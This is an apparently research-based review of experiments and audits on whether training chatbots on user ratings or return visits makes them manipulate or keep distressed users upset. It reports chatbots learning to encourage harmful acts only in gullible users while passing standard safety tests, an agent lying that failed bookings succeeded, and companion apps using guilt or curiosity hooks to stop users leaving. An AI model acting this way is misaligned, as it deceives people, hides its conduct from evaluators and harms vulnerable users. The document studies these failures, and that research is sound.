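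Real users would not all reward such replies, so Williams and colleagues also mixed susceptible users with users who preferred sound advice. The notes described the susceptible users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else sensible advice.

How the experiment selected training examples may help explain why so few susceptible users were enough. If 2% of users are susceptible, a batch of 160 conversations includes about three of them. If encouraging replies to those three get the highest ratings, they fill three of the ten places among the positive examples, so 2% of users supply 30% of the replies that training reinforces. Real ratings may be similarly biased, since few people leave one and those who do may feel unusually strongly.

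The chatbot could target gullible users without being told who they were. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to encourage harm in users who liked red but not in those who liked blue. In another, both groups began with identical messages, and the chatbot could tell them apart only from how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others. A chatbot could in principle use similar cues to identify people who come back more often when they remain upset.

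The experiment measured encouragement of harmful acts in therapy chats with a single reply. It could not measure how long users stayed distressed, because they sent no later messages. Encouraging a harmful act may not prolong distress, since a user told to go ahead and gamble might even feel calmer that evening. The chatbot was also rewarded for users' approval rather than for their return. The experiment therefore shows that training on ratings can cause a chatbot to harm a minority of simulated users whose ratings reward the harm, but not that it can teach a chatbot to prolong distress.

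Return visits came up once, in a version where the chatbot wrote out its reasoning before answering. In a conversation with a man addicted to methamphetamine, the chatbot wrote in its reasoning, "I need to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy". The reward did not depend on whether he came back. Williams and colleagues caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, so this line is weak evidence that the chatbot had learned to pursue return visits.

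### Why ordinary safety tests missed the change

Williams and colleagues checked whether standard tests would have detected the harmful chatbots. Two sycophancy tests measure whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question after the user suggests an answer, and whether it gives kinder feedback on a poem or argument the user claims to like or have written. A third test measures how often the model completes unfinished sentences with toxic language. Training often made little difference to the scores, even when every simulated user had rewarded harmful replies. When only 2% had done so, the scores were the same as before training.

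These tests include few, if any, users like those the chatbot had learned to target. A general empathy test could similarly miss a chatbot that dwells on problems with only one kind of distressed user. Examining replies to prompts like those used in training worked better, because a language model acting as judge could recognise the harmful therapy replies. But the judge often missed subtler manipulation in other settings, and usually only the developer has the training prompts.

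The remedies also had mixed results. Adding examples from datasets designed to teach safe behaviour did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. But it improved scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those scores would have thought the chatbot safer than it was.

The other remedy used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. This reduced but did not eliminate harm in the therapy setting. In another setting, where the chatbot tried to book flights or tickets with a tool that always failed, it learned to lie that the booking had succeeded. When trained with the filter, it stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking. Similarly, if a filter removed only replies that openly keep users upset, the chatbot might learn subtler ways to do so.

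### Which results later experiments support

Williams and colleagues found a similar rise in harmful behaviour when they trained Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. Later work suggests the result depends on the model, the instructions and the training method. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in adapted versions of the same settings. They measured how much more each model encouraged harm in susceptible users than in cautious ones.

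In the therapy setting, larger models developed this difference less. The rank correlation between model size and the largest difference during training was −0.84, where −1 would mean that every larger model had a smaller difference than every smaller one. But when the model was a general assistant and users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, larger models developed the difference more, with a correlation of +0.81. In that setting, the model had to infer from the way a message was written that the user wanted validation.

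To find the reason, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation. The results came close to those in the therapy setting only after they also described the users' vulnerabilities and removed the differences in writing style. The researchers suggest that larger models respond more cautiously to a clear warning but are also better at exploiting subtle cues. That would matter for a general chatbot because its instructions may not mention therapy even when an upset user is looking for it.

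Size itself did not seem to protect the larger models in therapy, since two models of about 7 billion parameters that had not received safety training did about as badly as the smallest chatbots. Developers also can't rely on testing the starting model to predict what the reward will teach it. Before training, three of Alibaba's Qwen models showed no measured difference between the two kinds of users, yet one ended up worse than the smallest Qwen models.

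The training method may also explain part of the difference from the 2024 results. Eshuijs and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which generated five replies to each message and reinforced those that scored better than the others. A harmful reply could be reinforced only if it appeared among those five. Williams and colleagues used KTO and searched 160 conversations for the highest-rated ones, so a rare harmful reply could more easily enter training.

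In both the therapy and the advice setting, the simulated users gave higher ratings to replies that asked a question and lower ratings to replies that referred the user to a professional. This suggests that a reward for satisfaction could teach a chatbot to keep asking questions, which might prolong conversations, although many of those questions may be helpful. The ratings are also a weak point, because Eshuijs and colleagues compared the model that supplied them only with another language model, and the two agreed poorly. The separate judge that scored harm agreed with the three researchers about as well as they agreed with one another.

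Training on simulated approval has had similar side effects outside therapy. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful behaviour rose in nine of ten combinations of model and behaviour, though often from a low base. On social media, the share of posts encouraging harmful behaviour rose from 1.60% to as much as 1.86% for one model and from 0.98% to 1.37% for the other. When real people compared sales pitches, they chose the trained model's version in 56% of 925 comparisons. This supports the simulation's prediction about what persuades customers, but doesn't support its predictions about harm.

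Evidence from training on real people's feedback is more limited. Williams and colleagues cited *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Jiaxin Wen and others, which reported that training on human feedback made models better at persuading people of wrong answers. A later ICLR Blogposts article, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, questions that result. Its main example is a reading task in which Wen and colleagues had cut the stories so short that at least 86% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model wasn't given the stories at all.

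When the post's researchers restored the stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% instead of teaching the model to mislead. They repeated only one of the experiment's settings and none of its tests with people. Micah Carroll, who co-led the 2024 therapy experiment, advised them. They accept that training on users' ratings has produced misleading chatbots in practice, and criticize only an experiment on evaluators' feedback. Their findings weaken one piece of evidence for the therapy results but do not contradict those results.

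In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that training a chatbot on real people's preferences can give it questionable habits. They trained a Llama model on people's ratings of chatbots' replies, then invited 530 of the same people back two years later. Participants talked to the trained models and the original without knowing which was which, and one of the four topics was their emotional well-being. They preferred the trained models, which were also more sycophantic, wordier and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Because participants also used the original model, we can attribute these differences to the additional training. But the experiment recorded preferences during short conversations and did not measure whether participants stayed upset for longer.

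### Ten rewards for a mental-health chatbot

Slingshot AI, the company behind the mental-health chatbot Ash, has come closest to directly testing whether rewards based on user signals favour distress. In September 2026 it reported experiments in which it trained the same chatbot on different rewards and recorded how often simulated users expressed distress. It then trained a version on a mixture of rewards and tested it with real users.

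The company first trained a model to predict 39 features of a user's future behaviour from the conversation so far. These covered 25 signals, some over several periods. For example, the model predicted whether the user would express appreciation within one, two or five messages, and whether they would return within one, three or seven days. A return counted only after a gap of at least eight hours. Other signals included the length of the user's messages, agreement, complaints, new insights, and commitments to a healthy action.

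Two of the signals concern distress directly: general distress, which is vague, and negative affect, in which the user names an emotion. A third, the "internalizing pattern", includes worry, rumination and withdrawal. All three describe what a user writes after a reply, so they measure how often people express distress, not how long it lasts.

The researchers combined the 39 predictions into ten rewards. Each reward was a sum of the predictions, weighted +1, −1 or 0. One counted only predicted agreement, and another only the three predictions of return. The largest used all 39, with penalties for expressed distress and for long user messages. The reward that the company later put into its product used 26, including return, appreciation, agreement and insight, but neither direct measure of distress.

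To compare the rewards, the researchers replayed about 1,500 conversation openings with simulated users. At each turn, they used the reward to select the best of four candidate replies (best-of-N selection), which left the chatbot's weights unchanged. In the control condition, they picked one of the four at random. Because only the selection rule differed, the comparison isolates the effect of using each reward to select among replies the chatbot already writes.

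The table shows results for five of the ten rewards. Each figure is a change in percentage points relative to random selection. With random selection, about 15.6% of the chatbot's replies led to a message expressing general distress and 12.7% to one expressing negative affect.

| What the reward favoured | Predicted return within three days | General distress | Negative affect |
|---|---|---|---|
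| Longer user messages | Lower | +2.40 | +2.59 |
| Return only | +0.78 | +0.07 | +0.63 |
| Agreement only | +1.47 | −2.91 | −1.22 |
| Mixture of 26 predictions | +1.54 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| Mixture of all 39 predictions | +1.98 | −1.32 | −0.54 |

Of the rewards tested, rewarding longer user messages most clearly increased expressed distress, as one would expect if people write more when they are upset or when the chatbot draws out painful feelings. But the same reward lowered predicted return, so the results don't support the full chain in which distress makes people write more and writing more makes them return more often. A company that rewarded message length to improve retention might get more distress and fewer visits.

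Greater disclosure could explain some of the increase. Another reward, which favoured signs of progress in therapy such as insight and plans to change, raised insight by 0.99 points but also general distress by 0.96 and negative affect by 1.04. Some conversations that help people understand their problems may therefore contain more distress. To tell whether longer messages reflect helpful disclosure or rumination, a developer would need to know whether users were better or worse later.

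The reward for agreement has the opposite problem. It lowered general distress by 2.91 points, but users also wrote 2.40 fewer words per message and expressed slightly fewer insights. They may have felt better, or the chatbot may have given them less reason to talk about what was wrong. The company lists suppressed disclosure among the failures that a single reward can cause. Rewarding agreement also raised agreement by 8.59 points, so flattery is probably part of the change too.

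### Which changes are larger than chance

The company tested 22 behaviours under each reward and adjusted for the number of tests. For the mixture of 26, four changes remained significant: users expressed more appreciation, agreement and positive emotion, and disagreed less. The tiny changes in general distress and negative affect were consistent with chance (adjusted p = 0.86 for both).

Those figures imply a standard error of about 0.35 to 0.45 points for general distress and 0.25 to 0.35 for negative affect. If the errors were similar under the other rewards, rewarding longer messages raised both measures by more than five standard errors, and rewarding agreement lowered general distress by more than six. Changes that large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

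The results for rewarding return alone are much less clear. General distress barely changed (0.07 points). Negative affect rose by 0.63, roughly two standard errors, which probably would not remain significant after adjustment for 22 tests. The internalizing pattern fell by 0.88 points. These figures do not show that rewarding return made simulated users more distressed.

They also don't show that such a reward is safe. Selecting for predicted return raised predicted return by only 0.78 points, about half as much as selecting with the mixture of 26. The company argues that return is too rare and distant an outcome to optimise well by itself. Because the increase was so small, the experiment reveals little about what would happen if training succeeded in raising return. Selection pressure was also limited because there were only four replies to choose from. With the mixture of 26, choosing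 among 64 replies instead of four raised predicted return by 3.74 points instead of 1.54, but the company did not report a similar test for return alone.

### From selecting replies to training the chatbot

The company then trained the chatbot to produce replies that scored highly under the mixture of 26, without choosing among candidates each time. It used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) on 3,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring replies. DPO trains a model to make the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the other, while limiting how far the model moves from the original.

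Training had a larger effect than selection. In simulated conversations, predicted return rose by 5.66 points. General distress rose by 1.43 points, though it had stayed flat under selection with the same mixture, and negative affect rose by 1.32 points. If the standard errors are similar to those estimated above, both increases are at least three standard errors from zero. Positive emotion and insight also rose, and users wrote 2.45 more words per message, so the chatbot may have led users to express more of every kind of feeling.

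Best-of-N selection takes less compute than training, but it can choose only among replies the chatbot already produces. Training can change which replies the chatbot produces and how it conducts the whole conversation. A reward that looks harmless in a test that selects among four replies may therefore have a different effect after thousands of training examples have strengthened the behavior it favors.

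For three weeks, the company compared the DPO-trained chatbot with the existing version of Ash in a live A/B test with about 6,700 users in each group. With the trained version, the share of users who returned within seven days was 2.60 percentage points higher (p = 0.0015), and the share who returned the next day was 2.15 points higher (p = 0.012). Sessions were 19% shorter, and users' total active time was 3% lower, though the difference in active time could be due to chance.

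The company used language models to label up to the first 50 messages of one session per user, for about 4,200 to 4,300 users in each group. Five of the 22 behaviours changed significantly, all in the direction the company wanted. Positive emotion rose from 10.0% to 11.9% of the classified exchanges, and agreement, appreciation, insight and reports of rewarding activities also increased.

Expressed distress did not change significantly. General distress went from 16.4% to 17.0% and negative affect from 20.0% to 20.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the change in general distress, calculated from the published p-value, is about −0.3 to +1.4 points. This interval includes zero and, barely, the 1.43-point increase that the simulation predicted. The test therefore rules out a large average rise in how often users expressed distress, but not a small one.

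The test also can't show whether distress episodes became shorter or longer. A session may be 19% shorter because the user felt better sooner or because she gave up while still upset, and the distress labels stop when she stops writing. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the return signal either, because the two versions of Ash differed in all of this additional training, and return was only one part of the mixture.

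### How far the simulated results can be trusted

The company built its simulated users with the DIAL method, which trains a simulator to write messages that are hard to distinguish from those of real users. It then checked its predictions against 43 comparisons between versions of its product from 16 earlier experiments. For each, it asked whether the predicted change in the value of a mixed reward had the same sign as the real change in seven-day return:

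| Comparisons included | Number | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| All | 43 | 65% |
| Significant in the simulation | 32 | 72% |
| Significant in the simulation and with real users | 14 | 86% |

The first result could be due to chance. The last is encouraging, but it is based on only 14 predictions, 12 of them correct, and it applies only where the result from real users was already significant. A developer deciding whether to release a new version has only the simulated result, so the 72% figure is more relevant. The simulation predicted the direction of a change more reliably than its size, and the company says it used the simulation only to rank options.

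This validation also tested only whether the simulator predicts which chatbot people will return to, so the simulator could still be wrong about which one leaves them upset. Simulated and real users seem to differ in how often they express some emotions. In the control groups, simulated users expressed negative affect in 12.7% of exchanges and real users in 20.0%. Real users were also more than twice as likely to express positive emotion or insight. Rates of general distress were much closer, at 15.6% for simulated users and 16.4% for real users. The chatbot versions and conversations also differed between the two groups, so the simulator may not be responsible for all of the differences.

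Kirk and colleagues found related problems when they used GPT-4o to simulate each of their 530 participants. The simulated participants ranked the chatbots in roughly the same order as the real ones, but they were much less accurate in predicting individual judgements, chose different topics and were more alike than real people. Slingshot AI trained its simulator specifically for this kind of conversation, so it may do better. But if its simulated users were also too alike, the simulation could miss a minority who return more often when upset, even if the average result was correct.

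Both the return predictor and the distress measure showed weaknesses on some of the trained models. When the company tried other training methods on the same mixture of rewards, one of them produced a chatbot that used "later" for about 70% of its words. The return predictor still gave this chatbot a gain of 7.01 points. General distress fell by 5.15 points, more than under any of the ten rewards, but simulated users wrote 5.53 fewer words per message and complained much more often. A company looking only at the return and distress scores would have concluded that this chatbot made people less distressed and more likely to return.

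Four small language models shared the labelling, with one judging each message. When all four labelled the same 5,000 exchanges, the company considered their agreement good enough to measure eight of the 22 behaviours. For another ten, it trusted only the direction of a change, and it recommended disregarding the remaining four. The behaviours behind its main findings on flattery and rumination were among those eight. The labels for therapeutic progress were less reliable, which makes it harder to tell whether an increase in distress accompanied useful work.

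Differences in the judges' standards matter less when comparing rewards. The same judge labelled the same position in the conversation under each reward, so a tendency to overuse a label would largely cancel out. For example, one judge found agreement in 8.5% of control exchanges and another in 22.2%, but all four found that rewarding agreement raised it by 7 to 9 percentage points. Comparing rewards this way doesn't correct errors that depend on the chatbot's replies, such as reading a user as calmer because the chatbot was warm.

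The company was also studying its own product, so its researchers had a commercial interest in finding a version that increased retention without harm. They chose the mixture's weights by hand and selected the version for release partly by reading simulated conversations and judging which they preferred. However, they reported the failed models, the poor agreement between judges and the weak validation in some detail. An independent group could test their conclusions more thoroughly with access to the same conversations and models.

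Finally, the company did not release the versions that looked harmful in simulation because it was concerned that they would encourage rumination or discourage vulnerable users from disclosing their feelings. This was a sensible precaution, but it means that nobody has tested whether the largest simulated increases in distress would occur in real users. The live test shows how people responded to the mixture that the company considered safest, but it provides little evidence of how they would respond if message length or return alone were rewarded.

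### The missing experiment

None of these experiments trained two chatbots that differed only in whether they received a retention signal, then measured how much longer users' distress lasted with the one that did. Such a comparison would directly test whether the signal caused the chatbot to prolong distress. Slingshot AI already has most of what this comparison needs, but no two of its ten rewards differ only in the weight they give to users returning.

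A developer could train one twin on the full mixture of 26 predictions and another on the mixture without the three return predictions. But removing them also changes the size and variability of the reward, which can affect how much the chatbot learns. The developer could instead keep the return predictions in both rewards but shuffle them between conversations for the second twin. The shuffled predictions would have the same range of values but carry no information about who was likely to return. The developer should also check that the twins moved a similar distance from their starting model, since a chatbot that has changed more may differ in many unrelated ways.

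The experiment should include a second pair trained on return alone, because rewards for insight or appreciation in a mixture may offset an incentive to keep people upset. If only the second pair showed a harmful effect, that would suggest that the other rewards were protective and that reducing their weight could be dangerous. If neither pair showed an effect, the developer would need to confirm that the return reward had raised return. Without that check, the result could have the same explanation as the weak effect of return in the ten-reward comparison.

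Developers need to train each twin several times because two runs with the same reward can produce different chatbots. Suppose a developer trains five pairs and finds that the twin with the return signal keeps users upset for 3, 1, 4, 0 and 2 minutes longer than its partner. The average prolongation effect is 2 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from just above 0 to just below 4. If the developer had trained only one of these pairs, the estimate could have been anywhere from 0 to 4 minutes. Testing that pair on thousands more users would make its estimate more precise but would not show how another run would turn out.

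Researchers should measure how long users are upset within a fixed period, including after they leave the chatbot. Simulated users can help screen the twin chatbots, particularly if the researchers vary how distress affects whether users return and check that the test detects a chatbot deliberately trained to prolong distress. That chatbot should never be released to real users. But the simulation can't establish how large the effect is on people, because its results depend on how its designers or its training data represent recovery.

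The training would take a company little computing time. Slingshot AI reported that a comparable run took about 12.6 hours on a single advanced graphics processor, so ten runs would take around 126 processor-hours. Testing the twins on distressed people would be much harder, and a company should not give people a version that it expects to harm them. But if its current chatbot was already trained with a retention signal, the company could test it against a twin trained without one. People assigned to the current chatbot would face no added risk from the signal, and the company could learn whether removing it helps people recover sooner.

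## Audits from outside with scripted users

Researchers outside a company usually can't examine its reward models or train a twin of its chatbot, but they can pose as users and record what the chatbot writes. These records can show whether the chatbot treats upset users differently from calm ones, and whether a new version behaves differently from an old one. Researchers developed many of these methods while auditing recommender systems, where they had the same lack of access.

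### What audits of social media feeds found

Auditors of feeds have used records donated by real users, automated accounts that imitate a type of user, and browser extensions that record or rearrange what people see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, used an extension to test whether Twitter's engagement-based ranking showed users more upsetting posts. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then read both sets, shuffled together, and rated how each tweet made them feel.

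The engagement-ranked tweets made readers angrier by 0.27 standard deviations, more anxious by 0.12 and sadder by 0.09, but also happier by 0.12. These effects are small; if the ratings followed a bell curve, even the largest would move an average tweet only to about the 61st percentile for anger. When the researchers re-ranked the same tweets by whether people said they wanted to see more like them, readers felt less angry, sad and anxious than they did with the engagement ranking.

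Milli and colleagues had expected the engagement ranking to make readers happier and less upset, because platforms test their rankings for retention and people might return to a feed that makes them feel good. The result is weak evidence against this argument, because the ratings describe reactions to single tweets and don't measure how anyone felt after closing the app. Detecting user tampering would also require following how the ranking changes people over time, which can't be done with a snapshot of one feed.

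In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to alter the feeds of some of the 1,256 X users in their study for a week in 2024. One experiment moved hostile political posts further down the feed, and another added more of them. Participants rated their feelings from 0 to 100 in short surveys within the feed. Moving hostile posts down lowered anger by about 5 points and sadness by about 4, and adding them raised both by similar amounts. However, a survey after the experiment found no significant effect on the emotions people had felt while reading social media that week, so a feed can upset people at the time without any detectable lasting effect.

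Participants can also drop out of such experiments. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), 17,095 people installed an extension that re-ranked posts on Facebook, X and Reddit, but only 9,386 kept it for at least a week. Dropouts can bias the results in the same way as upset users leaving a chatbot.

Automated accounts avoid this problem because the auditor controls their behavior. Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, created 30 new TikTok accounts. Half began with searches expressing distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and half with searches for help. A language model then scrolled through 40 recommended videos a day for a week. Some accounts watched mental-health videos for an extra 25 seconds, some skipped them, and some watched every video for about seven seconds.

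Mental-health videos filled about 45% of the feed for accounts that lingered on them, 11–13% for those that skipped them and 16–20% for those that treated all videos alike. The opening search had little effect on these percentages but affected the kind of mental-health videos shown. Among the accounts that lingered, those that had searched for help received more supportive than potentially harmful videos, and those that had expressed distress received more potentially harmful ones.

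The audit used only five accounts in each condition, and its labels for harmful and supportive videos were only moderately accurate. Its users were also simulations instructed to linger, so it shows how TikTok responds to someone who keeps watching such videos, but not how many distressed people do so. *AutoLike* (2025) goes further by training an automated account to find the actions that most efficiently steer a feed towards a chosen subject and mood, such as sad videos about mental health. This can find a bad outcome quickly but can't show how common it is.

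### What carries over to a chatbot

A feed ranks existing posts, so an auditor can compare its ranking with a simple alternative such as newest first. There is no such baseline for a chatbot, which writes its own replies, so the auditor has to compare it with another chatbot, an earlier version, or the same chatbot talking to a calmer user. An automated account can also scroll past a video without responding, whereas a simulated person has to answer what the chatbot has just asked. The two sides then influence each other, which makes it harder to tell which of them caused the conversation to go badly.

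In *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), researchers cloned simulated TikTok accounts so that the copies shared one history and then differed in a control setting. This is easier to do with a chatbot that accepts a whole conversation as input, because an auditor can resend the same history and change only the last message. The method works less well in an app that remembers earlier conversations, because the auditor can't see or reset everything the app has stored.

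Audits also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that earlier findings were hard to reproduce and held only for a short time. Companies update chatbots often, so auditors should record the date and exact version they tested and make sure the audit can be run again.

Donated conversations can show auditors what to look for. In *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* (2026), Hiniker, Chen and colleagues draw on the complete ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, interviews with people in romantic relationships with chatbots, and conversations in which a researcher posed as a user of Character.ai. They found that general-purpose chatbots often praised a request, answered it and then offered to do more. Some companion chatbots drew users into arguments by accusing them of not really loving the chatbot. Starting an argument is a more direct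 way to cause distress than offering to do more. But the paper gives examples, not frequencies, so an auditor would still have to measure how often these behaviors occur.

### Two hundred goodbyes to each of six apps

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues tested what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots by searching three sets of real conversations for words such as "goodbye" and "gtg". These appeared in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, 11.5% of those with the wellness app Flourish, and 11.8% of those from an earlier study of loneliness. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, but most people left without one, so a test that relies on goodbyes covers a minority of departures.

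The researchers then audited Flourish and five other apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai and Chai. The language model GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of casual messages with the app. The researchers then sent a goodbye picked at random from a fixed list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app, using new accounts or fresh conversations. None of the 1,200 goodbyes came from a person trying to leave, although the abstract calls them "real farewells".

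Two of the researchers classified the replies by hand, with very high agreement. Of the 200 replies from each app, they judged 118 from PolyBuzz to be manipulative, 114 from Talkie, 62 from Replika, 53 from Character.ai, 27 from Chai and none from Flourish. The widely quoted rate of 37% (374 of 1,000 replies) excludes Flourish. Including it would lower the rate to 31%. Both figures weight the apps equally regardless of how many people use them, so neither estimates how likely a typical user is to get a manipulative reply.

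The manipulative replies used six tactics, and some replies used more than one. De Freitas and colleagues tested five of the tactics in an online experiment with 1,161 real people. Participants chatted for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot built on GPT-4, then had to send a goodbye. The chatbot answered with either an ordinary farewell or one of the tactics, assigned at random, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. The table gives the share of manipulative replies that used each tactic in the audit, and the average number of messages participants sent and seconds they stayed after saying goodbye in the experiment.

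| Tactic | Example | Share in the audit | Messages after goodbye | Seconds after goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saying that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Implying that leaving will hurt the chatbot | "I exist solely for you" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 |
| Pressing for an answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.46 | 55 |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 98 |
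| Describing physical restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.59 | 63 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Continuing as before | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Ordinary farewell | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 0.23 | 16 |

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer than an ordinary farewell did. The paper's figure of up to 14 times more engagement comes from the tactic of hinting at something the user would miss. This hint led to 3.37 more messages than the control group sent after an ordinary farewell, which is over 14 times that group's average of 0.23. The ratio is so large partly because the control group wrote almost nothing. The hint also added about 82 seconds to the conversation.

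Participants also rated how they had felt when the reply arrived. In the statistical analysis, anger accounted for some of the extra messages under every tactic, but not for the extra time. Curiosity accounted for some of the effect of the hint. Neither guilt nor enjoyment accounted for any of the increase. This evidence about reasons is weaker than the evidence that the tactics worked, because the researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the emotions, and participants rated their emotions only after the conversation. Politeness seems to have mattered too. In 250 conversations where people stayed after a manipulative reply, the researchers found that about 43% answered politely and 75% repeated that they wanted to leave.

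A second experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. It raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment unchanged. In a third experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange and judged the fictional company behind it. Descriptions of restraint raised the average intention to stop using the app from 46 to 74 out of 100, and claims that leaving would hurt the chatbot raised it to 70. The hint had no significant effect on that intention, though people recognised it as more manipulative than an ordinary farewell. A company that relied on cancellations to detect problems might therefore keep the tactic that kept people chatting longest. The abstract gives a total of 3,300 participants, but the final samples of the three experiments add up to 3,458.

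The audit and experiments studied attempts to keep people from leaving, which is different from prolonging distress. The audit's simulated users made small talk, and the experiments did not recruit people who were upset or measure how long anger lasted. But the experiments showed that a chatbot's farewell can both anger people and get them to write more. A company that rewarded a chatbot for getting another message could therefore reward a reply that had just upset someone.

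### Simulated users in distress

Researchers have also tested how chatbots treat upset users over longer conversations, using language models to play the users. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) created 30 simulated users by combining five vulnerabilities, such as depression and insecure attachment, with six aims, such as seeking reassurance or becoming dependent on the chatbot. Each simulated user had three conversations of up to ten turns with each of nine chatbots, 810 conversations in total. Another language model scored the chatbots' behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

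The scores differed greatly between chatbots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average, 1.02, which is close to the minimum, and GPT-5 was next at 3.02. Newer versions generally scored better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. This counts against a trend of each new generation treating vulnerable users worse, although the scores don't measure how long distress lasts. All nine chatbots date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to the ones people use now.

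The team also simulated psychologically healthy users with the same six aims, and the chatbots' behaviour towards them was less concerning. This makes it more likely that the chatbots were responding to the user's vulnerability and not just to the request. Among the vulnerable users, the chatbots' behaviour was least concerning towards those who mainly wanted reassurance or short-term relief from distress. These users are probably the most like the upset users whom a retention reward might affect.

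The chatbots' behaviour became more concerning as the conversations went on. But the simulated users were told to plan messages likely to provoke a failure, so they may have pressed harder with each turn. Real people rarely try to make a chatbot fail. The scores also depend on the models used to run the test. When GPT-5 replaced the Claude models as both simulated user and judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average rose from 1.02 to 1.9. The judge's scores correlated moderately with those of individual clinicians (0.49), and the clinicians' scores correlated at 0.41 with one another.

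In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested the live Replika app, with whatever instructions and memory the company had given it. Their nine simulated users represented people with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder or an eating disorder, and members of the misogynistic "incel" community. After 40 exchanges to get acquainted, each user raised a series of difficult subjects, spending up to 15 turns on each. Of the app's 1,674 replies, 15.2% were harmful, and some of these treated self-harm or extreme dieting as normal.

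A classifier labelled curiosity as the main emotion in 39.8% of Replika's replies and caring in 20.7%. Juneja and Lomidze suggest that the curiosity draws users out and keeps them engaged. It could also keep an upset person talking about what upset them. But all nine scripted users belonged to high-risk groups, so the test can't show whether Replika asks distressed people more questions than it asks others.

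Other tests try to measure whether the simulated user feels better. In *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories*, GPT-4o played distressed users in conversations of about 40 turns with 18 models. When nothing else went wrong, the user's mood returned to neutral fairly quickly. It recovered more slowly when the researchers introduced further setbacks, such as meeting more successful relatives at a family gathering. In English conversations, the user's average mood ranged from 33.9 with the worst model to 49.0 with the best, on a scale where 100 is most positive. A ByteDance model designed for role-play scored 34.9, and the company's general-purpose model scored 47.2.

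That gap is consistent with companionship training making a chatbot worse at relieving distress, but the two models may differ in many other ways. The researchers also made the models use particular support strategies, so the results may not reflect how the models behave in a real product.

Fonseca and colleagues had four models talk with seven simulated caregivers who had just learned of a relative's dementia. Stress fell with every model, and the differences between models were small enough to be due to chance. But with only 28 conversations, the test could easily have missed a real difference. The caregiver's profile explained about half of the variation in how much emotions changed, more than the choice of model did. Fonseca and colleagues also warn that the apparent relief may be linguistic mirroring, in which the language model playing the caregiver picks up the chatbot's calmer language.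 A real caregiver might not feel the same relief.

Some tests set the user's mood in advance. The simulated users in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) follow a timetable that has them express more blame, disdain or frustration around the middle of the conversation. This helps test whether a chatbot stays civil under pressure, but an auditor can't attribute the user's anger to the chatbot. A test can also have too few repeats. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) uses the same simulated user for every model, which makes the comparison fairer, but it runs only one conversation of at most six turns for each scenario and model, so one unlucky reply could change the result for that scenario.

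### An audit with matched scripts

An audit could avoid many of these problems by sending a chatbot pairs of conversations that differ in only one respect. For the woman whose sister has gone quiet, the auditor could write a short history and vary three details:

| What varies | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | "I'm a bit puzzled by it." | "I feel sick about it." |
| Vulnerability | "My flatmate says to give it time." | "I have nobody else to talk to." |
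| Leaving | "I've got the evening free." | "I should go to bed now." |

Each script has eight versions, because the user can be distressed or not, isolated or not, and trying to leave or not. Comparing the chatbot's replies across versions would show which of these it responds to, and whether it responds only to some combination. For example, when a user puzzled by someone's silence tries to leave, the chatbot might say good night, but it might ask an upset user what she did to deserve the silence.

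The main test should use fixed user messages. *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026) does this by cutting Reddit posts into pieces and sending them in order, whatever the chatbot replies, so every model gets the same story. But the user never answers the chatbot's questions, which looks stranger the longer the conversation lasts. The auditor could keep the fixed scripts to a few turns and separately use adaptive simulated users to explore longer conversations. The auditor should then test any pattern found that way with new fixed scripts.

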